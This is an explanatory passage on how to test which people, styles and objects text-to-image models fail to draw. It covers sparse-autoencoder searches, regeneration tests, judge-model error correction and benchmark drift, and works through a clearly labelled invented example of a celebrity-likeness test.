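All four models suppressed more concepts than they exaggerated. Besides bird feeders and DVD discs, they suppressed plain white areas on documents. They exaggerated wooden backgrounds and the dark shadows under animals. Some failures were specific to one model. For example, Kandinsky left out pans that the other three drew.

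Stable Diffusion 1.5's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with Stable Diffusion 2.1's, but much lower correlations with PixArt's (0.41) and Kandinsky's (0.46). All four models learned at least partly from LAION-5B, so the shared data can't explain everything they left out. Concepts that were rare in the real pictures tended to have larger errors, which is consistent with evidence that models need many pictures of a person or style to reproduce it.

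The suppressed white areas may also affect logos, which often appear on a plain background, but the team didn't test logos. The models are several generations old, so the leading products of 2026 may not have the same blindspots.

### Why the method would miss most named people

A sample of 10,000 pictures is too small to find gaps in the coverage of individual people. About 90,000 of the 2.3 billion image-text pairs used to train Stable Diffusion 1.1 contain pictures of Johnny Depp. A random sample of 10,000 of those 2.3 billion pairs would contain 0.4 pictures of him on average, so it would probably contain none. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not capture the long tail.

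The formula may also hide rare subjects. Suppose a concept appears in 10 of the 10,000 real pictures, with an activation of 20 each time, and in none of the generated ones. Its average activation falls from 0.02 to 0, which gives a score of about 0.495. That score looks almost perfect, even though the model never draws the concept. Researchers can use the formula to find such a gap only if they rescale the activations or average them over just the pictures that contain the concept.

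A larger sample would help only if the dictionary had suitable concepts. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that every sparse autoencoder has built-in assumptions about how a network represents concepts, and that these affect which concepts it can detect. If a dictionary has an entry for "woman with long dark hair" but none for a particular actress, a stranger with the same hair will activate that entry as strongly as the actress does.

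A good match can be misleading too. Bohacek and colleagues examined the individual pictures that differed least from the real ones and found that the models had copied memorised templates, such as the outline of a piece of clothing. Copying a template isn't evidence that a model could draw the same subject in a new scene.

*RAIGen*, presented at a 2026 conference, describes another way to search without a preset list. The method looks for social, cultural or stylistic features that a model has learned but rarely draws. It could uncover an illustration style that hardly ever appears by default, but it can't find a person the model never learned, because the model has no representation of that person.

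### Redrawing real pictures from their descriptions

In a regeneration test, a person or a captioning model describes a real picture, an image generator draws a new one from the description, and an evaluator compares the two. Any real picture can serve as a test, including one of a subject that nobody thought to list.

Meng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Image Regeneration*, had GPT-4V list the objects in a picture, their details and the relations between them. A language model turned the list into several prompts with the same meaning. The system kept the generated picture closest to the original, wrote feedback on the differences and revised the prompt. It did this for four rounds, working in turn on the overall image, style, colour and details.

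The team tested eight models. These four show the range of results:

| Model | CLIP similarity to the original | DINOv2 similarity to the original | GPT-4V content score | Human content rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 90.8% | 91.7% | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| SDXL | 90.2% | 92.4% | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Juggernaut XL v9 | 93.8% | 95.3% | 0.77 | 0.71 |

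CLIP scores barely differed between SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.4, although people rated SDXL's content much higher. GPT-4V's scores followed the human ratings more closely. But those ratings measured how well a picture matched the prompt, so even a high rating doesn't show that a portrait has the right face.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL did poorly on portraits even after the system revised the prompts. Words may not have specified the faces well enough, or the models may have been bad at drawing any face, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

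### When the caption leaves out the name

Suppose the real picture is a press photograph of Idris Elba, and the description is "a smiling man with a short beard and a dark suit". A model can follow this perfectly and draw someone else. The conclusion of a regeneration test depends on both the caption and the method of comparison:

| Caption | General comparison | Face network |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out his name | A stranger can pass | A model will probably fail even if it has learned his face |
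| Includes his name | A stranger can still pass | A model passes if it draws a good likeness |

A test can therefore reveal a coverage gap for Elba only if it has both his name and a suitable way to compare pictures. A test with only a face network will find gaps that may not exist. Bohacek and colleagues used the original LAION captions, some of which include names, but they used DINOv2, a general vision network, to compare the pictures.

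The same blindness affects a more recent test. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, published a comparison of four production systems in August 2026. They started with about 7,000 photographs that people had described, and used a language model to choose the 48 descriptions that seemed hardest to draw. GPT-5.4-Pro wrote a weighted checklist for each generated picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then applied it, with the original photograph for reference:

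score = 100 × (points for requirements met − penalties for errors) / points available

One prompt was for a mailbox shaped like a car. FLUX.2 drew an ordinary mailbox with wheels and lost 10 of the 54 available points for it. It lost another 17 for faulty geometry, unrequested objects and garbled text, so it scored 100 × (44 − 17) / 54 = 50. Nano Banana Pro scored 100 on the same prompt.

Over all 48 prompts, Nano Banana Pro averaged 84.8, FLUX.2 82.3, Ideogram 3.0 65.7 and Hunyuan 3.0 63.3. The order of the top two is uncertain because they are only 2.5 points apart and the judge belongs to the same Gemini family as Nano Banana Pro.

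These scores barely measure likeness. The judge assigned each error one of 11 codes, such as a wrong count, a missing element or garbled text, and no code was for a wrong identity. The judge could penalise a misspelled name on an engraved monument, but it had no specific code for a stranger's face in a portrait of the same person.

Abdoli and colleagues also excluded prompts that a provider's content filter blocked, so the benchmark can't show how well the products would have drawn those subjects.

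### A different meaning of "concept coverage"

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Generative Models*, measure "concept coverage" without comparing generated pictures with real ones. They chose 30 human actions, such as running and reading a book, and generated 500 pictures of each. A model that answers questions about images then checked whether each picture showed the action.

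In the closed version, the question names the action, as in "Is the person crying?", and the score is the share of pictures that get a "yes". The open version asks several times what the person is doing and groups answers that mean the same thing. A picture counts only if the most common answer is correct and the answers are consistent enough. The researchers measure consistency with entropy, which is 0 when all the answers agree:

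entropy = −(p₁ × ln p₁ + p₂ × ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group. If the model answers "crying" four times and "shouting" once, the entropy is about 0.50, which is below the team's limit of 0.8, so the picture counts. If it answers "crying" twice, "shouting" twice and "singing" once, the entropy is about 1.05, so the picture doesn't count.

SDXL averaged 94.3% on closed questions and 86.5% on open ones, but for crying it scored 64.0% and 35.6%. A measure based on CLIPScore gave the same pictures 98.2%, while human reviewers found that 71.1% showed the action.

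This method can reveal an unexpectedly weak concept, but only if the concept is already on the list. It is also easier to apply to actions than to people. A question such as "Is this Idris Elba?" reveals the expected answer, and the judge has to recognize him from memory.

### Can the comparison tell two faces or two painters apart?

If an embedding can't tell similar-looking people apart, one generated picture can cover real photographs of many of them. The coverage score could then be high even if the model had not learned any of their faces. None of the general searches above includes a direct test of this problem:

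| Method | How it compares pictures | Two faces | Two painters |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID and early coverage tests | A network trained on ImageNet | Not trained to identify people | Less reliable for pictures unlike ordinary photographs |
| Coverage with detailed captions | CLIP | Poor | Partly able |
| Sparse autoencoder | DINOv2 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Regeneration in 2024 | CLIP, DINOv2 and GPT-4V | Not tested | Not tested |
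| Regeneration in 2026 | A checklist and a judge model | No error code | No error code |

CLIP can only partly distinguish between painters. In the WikiArt test described earlier, it found the right artist about three times in five.

An embedding trained on ordinary photographs may be unreliable for cartoons and logos. Naeem and colleagues found that such embeddings behaved unexpectedly on images very unlike their training photographs. For handwritten digits and pictures of sound frequencies, even an untrained network with random weights gave more sensible results.

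Evaluators can check an embedding by replacing the generated pictures with real photographs of strangers. Suppose a collection has 20 photographs of an actress. The evaluators choose photographs of other women of similar age and ethnicity and calculate the fraction of the 20 that these cover. The score should be close to zero. If it is 0.8, a generator that draws only strangers could also score 0.8. For Monet's paintings, they could use landscapes by another Impressionist, such as Alfred Sisley.

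A specialised face or style network should do better on this check, but somebody must first suspect a gap in faces or styles to use one. A face network can't detect that a model can't draw woodcuts. It therefore makes sense to search the whole collection with a general embedding, then use specialised networks to look for missing individuals within each kind of picture, even where the general search found no gap.

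## How should a test for these gaps be designed so that its score can be trusted?

A trustworthy test uses many subjects, compares each generated picture with real ones, and has people check a sample of the automatic scores. The example below, including its results, is invented. It tests how well a new model draws real people, but the same steps would work for painters, logos or characters, each scored separately.

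### Choosing the people

The tester should choose the names before seeing any pictures the model generates, because dropping names afterwards would change the score. Fame affects likeness so strongly that the list needs a planned mix of well-known and obscure people. To get this mix, the tester counts the captioned pictures of each candidate in an open dataset, searching under every name the captions might use. The tester then divides the candidates into four groups by count and picks 30 at random from each group. If the model's developer keeps its training data private, these counts are only a rough guide to how many pictures of each person the model was trained on.

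Equal groups include enough obscure people to measure, but the overall average no longer describes what users typically get, since most of them probably ask for famous people.

### Reference pictures and prompts

For each person, the tester collects five real photographs from different years and checks by hand that they show the right person. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes comparing every picture in one set with every picture in the other and averaging the scores. With five photographs and four generated portraits, that makes 20 comparisons, and one unusual photograph affects only four of them. The tester uses photographs of similar-looking strangers to set the cut-off score between a pass and a failure.

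The prompts should name the person without describing the face. Putting "the actress" before a name is acceptable because it distinguishes her from other people with the same name, but adding "with a narrow face and red hair" would give the model part of the answer. Such help can raise the score. In *KnowVis*, a benchmark of world knowledge published in November, the pass rate rose from 27.1% to 40.8% when Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote prompts to state the relevant facts as visual instructions.

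The tester writes two prompts for each name, one for a plain portrait and one for a scene such as a bus stop in the rain, and generates two pictures from each. A name counts as a success if at least three of the four pictures pass. The tester sets this rule in advance too, because requiring only one picture to pass could give a very different score from requiring all four.

### Why more pictures don't replace more people

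With 100 people and a success rate of 60%, the margin of error for a 95% interval is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.096, or about 10 percentage points

The true rate for people like these is therefore probably between 50% and 70%. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would require testing about 370 people.

It is tempting to score all 400 pictures separately and use 400 in the formula, which would give a margin of only 4.8 points. But four pictures of one actress are not four independent tests, because a model that has learned her face will usually get most of them right. If r is the correlation between results for the same person, the pictures are worth roughly this many independent ones:

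effective number = 400 / (1 + 3 × r)

If r is 0.8, that is about 118, and the margin is 8.9 points. The extra 300 pictures reduce the margin by less than a point.

Generating several pictures per prompt helps because a single picture may be unusually good or bad. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that with one picture per prompt, chance alone moved a benchmark score by about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 points for FLUX.2-klein. Averaging four pictures per prompt cut this to 0.6 and 1.2 points. These figures cover only the variation between pictures generated from the same prompts, and don't include the uncertainty from testing one set of people instead of another.

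### Refusals and results

Some products block certain names, but not always consistently. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) sent each image-editing request five times under identical conditions, and a GPT model sometimes refused and sometimes accepted the same request. The tester therefore tries each name up to five times, counts it as blocked only if every attempt fails, and reports the share of refused attempts separately.

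The results might look like this:

| Captioned pictures of the person | Names | Blocked | Correct, of those drawn | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 30 | 0 | 8 of 30 | 27% | 14% to 44% |
| 100 to 999 | 30 | 2 | 16 of 28 | 57% | 39% to 73% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 30 | 6 | 19 of 24 | 79% | 60% to 91% |
| 10,000 or more | 30 | 12 | 17 of 18 | 94% | 74% to 99% |
| All | 120 | 20 | 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |

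The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than the simple formula above for small groups and rates near 100%. They are wide enough that the tester can't be sure the third group really does worse than the fourth. The gap between the first and last groups is much too large to be due to chance.

The overall figure of 60% doesn't show most of this. If 70% of the requests that the product accepted were for people in the most common group, and 20%, 8% and 2% were for people in the other three groups, in order, the model would succeed on about 87% of requests. Both figures are correct, but the first measures success across the tested names and the second across requests, so the report needs a separate row for each group. If the 20 blocked names are included as unknowns, the success rate on all 120 names could be anywhere from 50% to 67%.

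Two models being compared should draw the same people. Suppose the second model gets 70 of the 100 right, including 15 that the first got wrong, but fails on 5 that the first got right. The difference is 10 points, with a margin of about 8.5. If each model had drawn a different 100 people, the margin would be about 13 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

### How often does a judge model get it wrong?

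These intervals don't account for the scorer's mistakes. KnowVis provides some of the best recent evidence on how often a judge model makes them. Its judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answers a list of questions about each picture, and a case passes only if the picture meets every requirement. On 480 pictures, the judge's results matched human labels on 94.5% of questions and 88.1% of whole cases.

A case has about six required questions. If the judge's errors were independent, it would get all six right only about 71% of the time. It is right about whole cases much more often than that, which suggests that its errors are concentrated in a few difficult pictures or often occur in cases that fail anyway.

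When the judge flagged a failure on a question, it was right 92.1% of the time (its precision). It found 80.2% of the failures that people had found (its recall). A tester can use these two figures to estimate the real number of failures. If the judge flags 30 answers, about 27.6 of them are real failures, and these make up 80.2% of the total:

real failures = 30 × 0.921 / 0.802 ≈ 34

This works only if the error rates carry over to the new test, and they may not. Yu and colleagues used half of the 480 cases to refine the judge's instructions, so its agreement on the full set may be inflated. When they reran the judge with the same settings, its precision was 83.6% and its recall 74.4%. GPT 5.5 found only 69.1% of the failures. The human labels are also imperfect, since five annotators all agreed on only 82.6% of a sample of 288 questions.

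Rankings were more stable than error rates. The top two of ten image models stayed the same with every judge, and no model moved by more than two places.

KnowVis also covers world knowledge broadly, with questions such as whether a convex lens makes parallel rays of light converge, which a judge can know from a textbook. Recognising a minor actress or noticing that a bar in a logo is slightly too short requires different knowledge and finer vision, so the tester can't assume the judge will be 94.5% accurate at either.

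### Correcting the score

The judge's precision also depends on how common failures are. The KnowVis figures imply that about 21% of its questions ended in failure and that the judge wrongly flagged about 1.8% of the correct answers. A stronger model makes fewer real errors, so false alarms make up a larger share of what the judge flags.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that avoids this problem:

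true success rate = (share passed + c − 1) / (c + s − 1)

Here c is the share of wrong answers that the judge catches, and s is the share of right answers that it passes. With the KnowVis figures, c is 0.802 and s is 0.982. If the judge flags 30 answers out of 100, it passes 70%, and the corrected success rate is 0.502 / 0.784, or 64%. That means 36 failures, compared with 34 from the shortcut. If the judge flags only 5 out of 100, the shortcut gives nearly 6 failures, which implies that the judge was too lenient, but this formula gives about 4, which implies that it was too strict.

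To apply the correction to the portraits, the tester needs the scorer's error rates for this task. Suppose people check 200 additional sets of four portraits, and the automatic scorer catches 80 of the 100 bad sets and passes 98 of the 100 good ones. The model's 60% then becomes (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or about 51%. The margin grows from 10 points to about 13. Most of the increase comes from dividing by 0.78, and about one point comes from uncertainty in the estimated error rates. Although it is less precise, the corrected result better describes what is known.

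Even if generating pictures costs nothing, people still need to label some of the examples. In one example from Lee and colleagues, an automated judge catches 70% of wrong answers, passes 90% of right ones and passes 30% of all answers. Narrowing the full width of the confidence interval to less than 10 percentage points then takes about 200 human-labelled examples, no matter how many more the judge scores alone.

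The tester also needs to measure the scorer's error rates separately for each model. Suppose two models both succeed on 60% of people, but the second model's failures look more like the right person, so the scorer catches 80% of the first model's failures and only half of the second's. The scorer would pass 67% of the first model's people and 79% of the second's, a 12-point difference between models that are equally accurate. Correcting both scores with the first model's error rates would widen the difference to about 15 points.

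*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this problem in answers from language models. In one test of biology questions, using a shared correction put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking whether c + s − 1 is similar for the models before sharing a correction between them. In the example, it is 0.78 for one model and 0.48 for the other.

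### When the judge doesn't know the person

If a judge model has never learned an obscure actress's face, it cannot detect that a portrait shows someone else and can only check whether it shows a plausible woman in the requested scene. A good image generator will almost always pass that check, so the first row of the imaginary table might show 90% instead of 27%, and the results would hide the coverage gap where it is widest.

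Giving the judge reference pictures addresses this problem because it can compare faces instead of relying on memory. *Verifying Cross-modal Entity Consistency in News using Vision-language Models* (2025) describes a related task, in which models check whether a news photograph shows the people, places and events mentioned in its text. Without reference pictures, the models generally did worst on people. Adding them improved the results for people and events.

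A scorer that works well on rare subjects in general may still be weak on faces. *RefVNLI* (2025) presents a scorer that agreed with human preferences better than the alternatives on subjects such as little-known dishes and animals identified by their scientific names. But the raters in that test judged whether a picture was a good general depiction, not whether it matched a particular reference, and that standard suits dishes much better than people.

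The judge may also decline to identify people. In an example from *MMPB* (2025), GPT-4o answered "Unknown" when asked whether a person was in a picture, even after seeing a labelled reference image. GPT-4o attributed this to safety rules, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. *MultiPriv* (2025), which tests how models handle personal information, reports that high refusal rates partly hid what some models could perceive.

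If the judge declines to answer, the tester should record the score as missing rather than count the portrait as a failure, because the refusal is not a fault in the product being tested. Scoring with a face-recognition network avoids these refusals.

Before scoring any generated pictures, the tester can show the judge a real photograph of each person that is not among the five references, and a photograph of a similar-looking stranger. The judge should accept the first and reject the second. If it accepts both for many obscure people, its scores for that group are worthless, and people or a face-recognition network will have to judge those pictures instead.

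### Which errors do judges miss?

An automatic judge's average accuracy can hide large differences between kinds of failure. *FineGRAIN* reports that its judge agreed with people 67.4% of the time across 27 kinds of failure, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore, a common measure of whether a picture matches its prompt. But for surreal scenes, the judge disagreed with people on more than half of the pictures.

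All five image models failed every prompt that involved counting objects or long passages of text, so a judge that always reported a failure would have agreed with people perfectly in those two categories. The team describes the judge as close to human performance in both, but these results don't show that it could recognise a correct picture. A tester should check the judge on both good and bad pictures in every category.

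The wording of the question matters too. In some categories, the judge was more likely to approve a picture when it could see the original prompt. FineGRAIN's usual method avoids this by asking "How many dogs are in this image?" rather than whether there are three. A separate language model then compares the answer with the prompt.

A tester could use a similar test for faces, a line-up. The judge sees the generated portrait and unnamed photographs of the intended person and four others of similar age, sex and ethnicity, then picks the closest match. A judge who guessed would be right 20% of the time. A correct choice shows only that the portrait looks more like the intended person than like the other four, so a line-up is a useful check but doesn't replace a cut-off.

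### Scores that drift as models improve

A judge that was reliable when a benchmark came out may become unreliable later. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, call this benchmark drift. They studied the original GenEval, whose 553 short prompts test objects, colours, numbers and positions, and collected 23,226 human judgements of pictures from eight models. Six of the models show the pattern:

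| Model | GenEval's automatic score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The automatic score was within about 3 points of the human score for the two oldest models but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. It also placed Gemini behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people ranked Gemini first.

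The cause seems to be GenEval's object detector, which was trained on COCO, an older collection of everyday photographs. Dining tables in COCO usually have chairs or people around them, and the detector failed to find the table in a picture generated by Bagel. In a later check described in *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 83.7% of 227 pictures that GenEval had failed. GPT-5.5 may be too lenient, and the check couldn't reveal bad pictures that GenEval had passed, but the result also suggests that GenEval wrongly fails some good pictures.

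Replacing the detector with a judge model doesn't solve the problem permanently. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models as judges by asking each whether a picture matched its whole prompt. Each model's answers matched people's judgments well for pictures from generators older than the model, but less well for pictures from newer ones. Asking about each part of the prompt separately reduced this drop in agreement.

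Drift led GenEval to reject good pictures because they looked unfamiliar, but it could have the opposite effect on likeness tests. Newer generators may produce more convincing portraits of strangers, which a judge would be more likely to accept as the celebrity. The tester can use the same people and reference photographs to keep results comparable from year to year, but needs to remeasure the scorer's errors for each new generation of models. Kamath and colleagues also recommend open-source judges, since a company can change or withdraw a commercial one and make old scores impossible to reproduce.

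### Judge models and experts

Even a judge trained on expert ratings can miss differences that experts consider large. For Qwen-Image-Bench, Li and colleagues trained a judge on more than 130,000 pictures labelled by art-school graduates. Senior experts then rated the output of 18 image models separately. The judge's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.92 with the experts' ranking for Chinese prompts and 0.90 for English ones, which sounds close to interchangeable. The scores themselves are less reassuring:

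| Model | Judge model, out of 100 (Chinese prompts) | Experts, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 64.69 | 9.10 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 59.82 | 8.71 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 59.65 | 7.43 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 59.45 | 8.63 |
| FLUX.2 Max | 55.33 | 4.49 |
| Qwen Image 2512 | 52.06 | 5.45 |

A high rank correlation between the judge and the experts is easy to achieve when the models range from very good to poor, and it is weak evidence that the judge can rank models of similar quality. The judge scored GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro 0.2 points apart, while the experts put Nano Banana Pro ahead by 1.2 points out of 10, about 18% of the range across the 18 models. The judge ranked FLUX.2 Max ninth and Qwen Image 2512 twelfth, while the experts ranked them thirteenth and eighth.

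Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring methods. The judge marks up to 56 features and averages them in stages, while the experts gave overall ratings for five broad qualities. An expert can mark a picture down heavily for one fault that ruins it, whereas averaging would dilute the effect of that fault. A wrong face is such a fault, and neither method scores it separately.

The experts trained in photography, directing and fine arts, which qualifies them to judge composition or lighting but not to recognise a little-known politician. For a likeness test, human raters need to know the person or be able to study the reference photographs.
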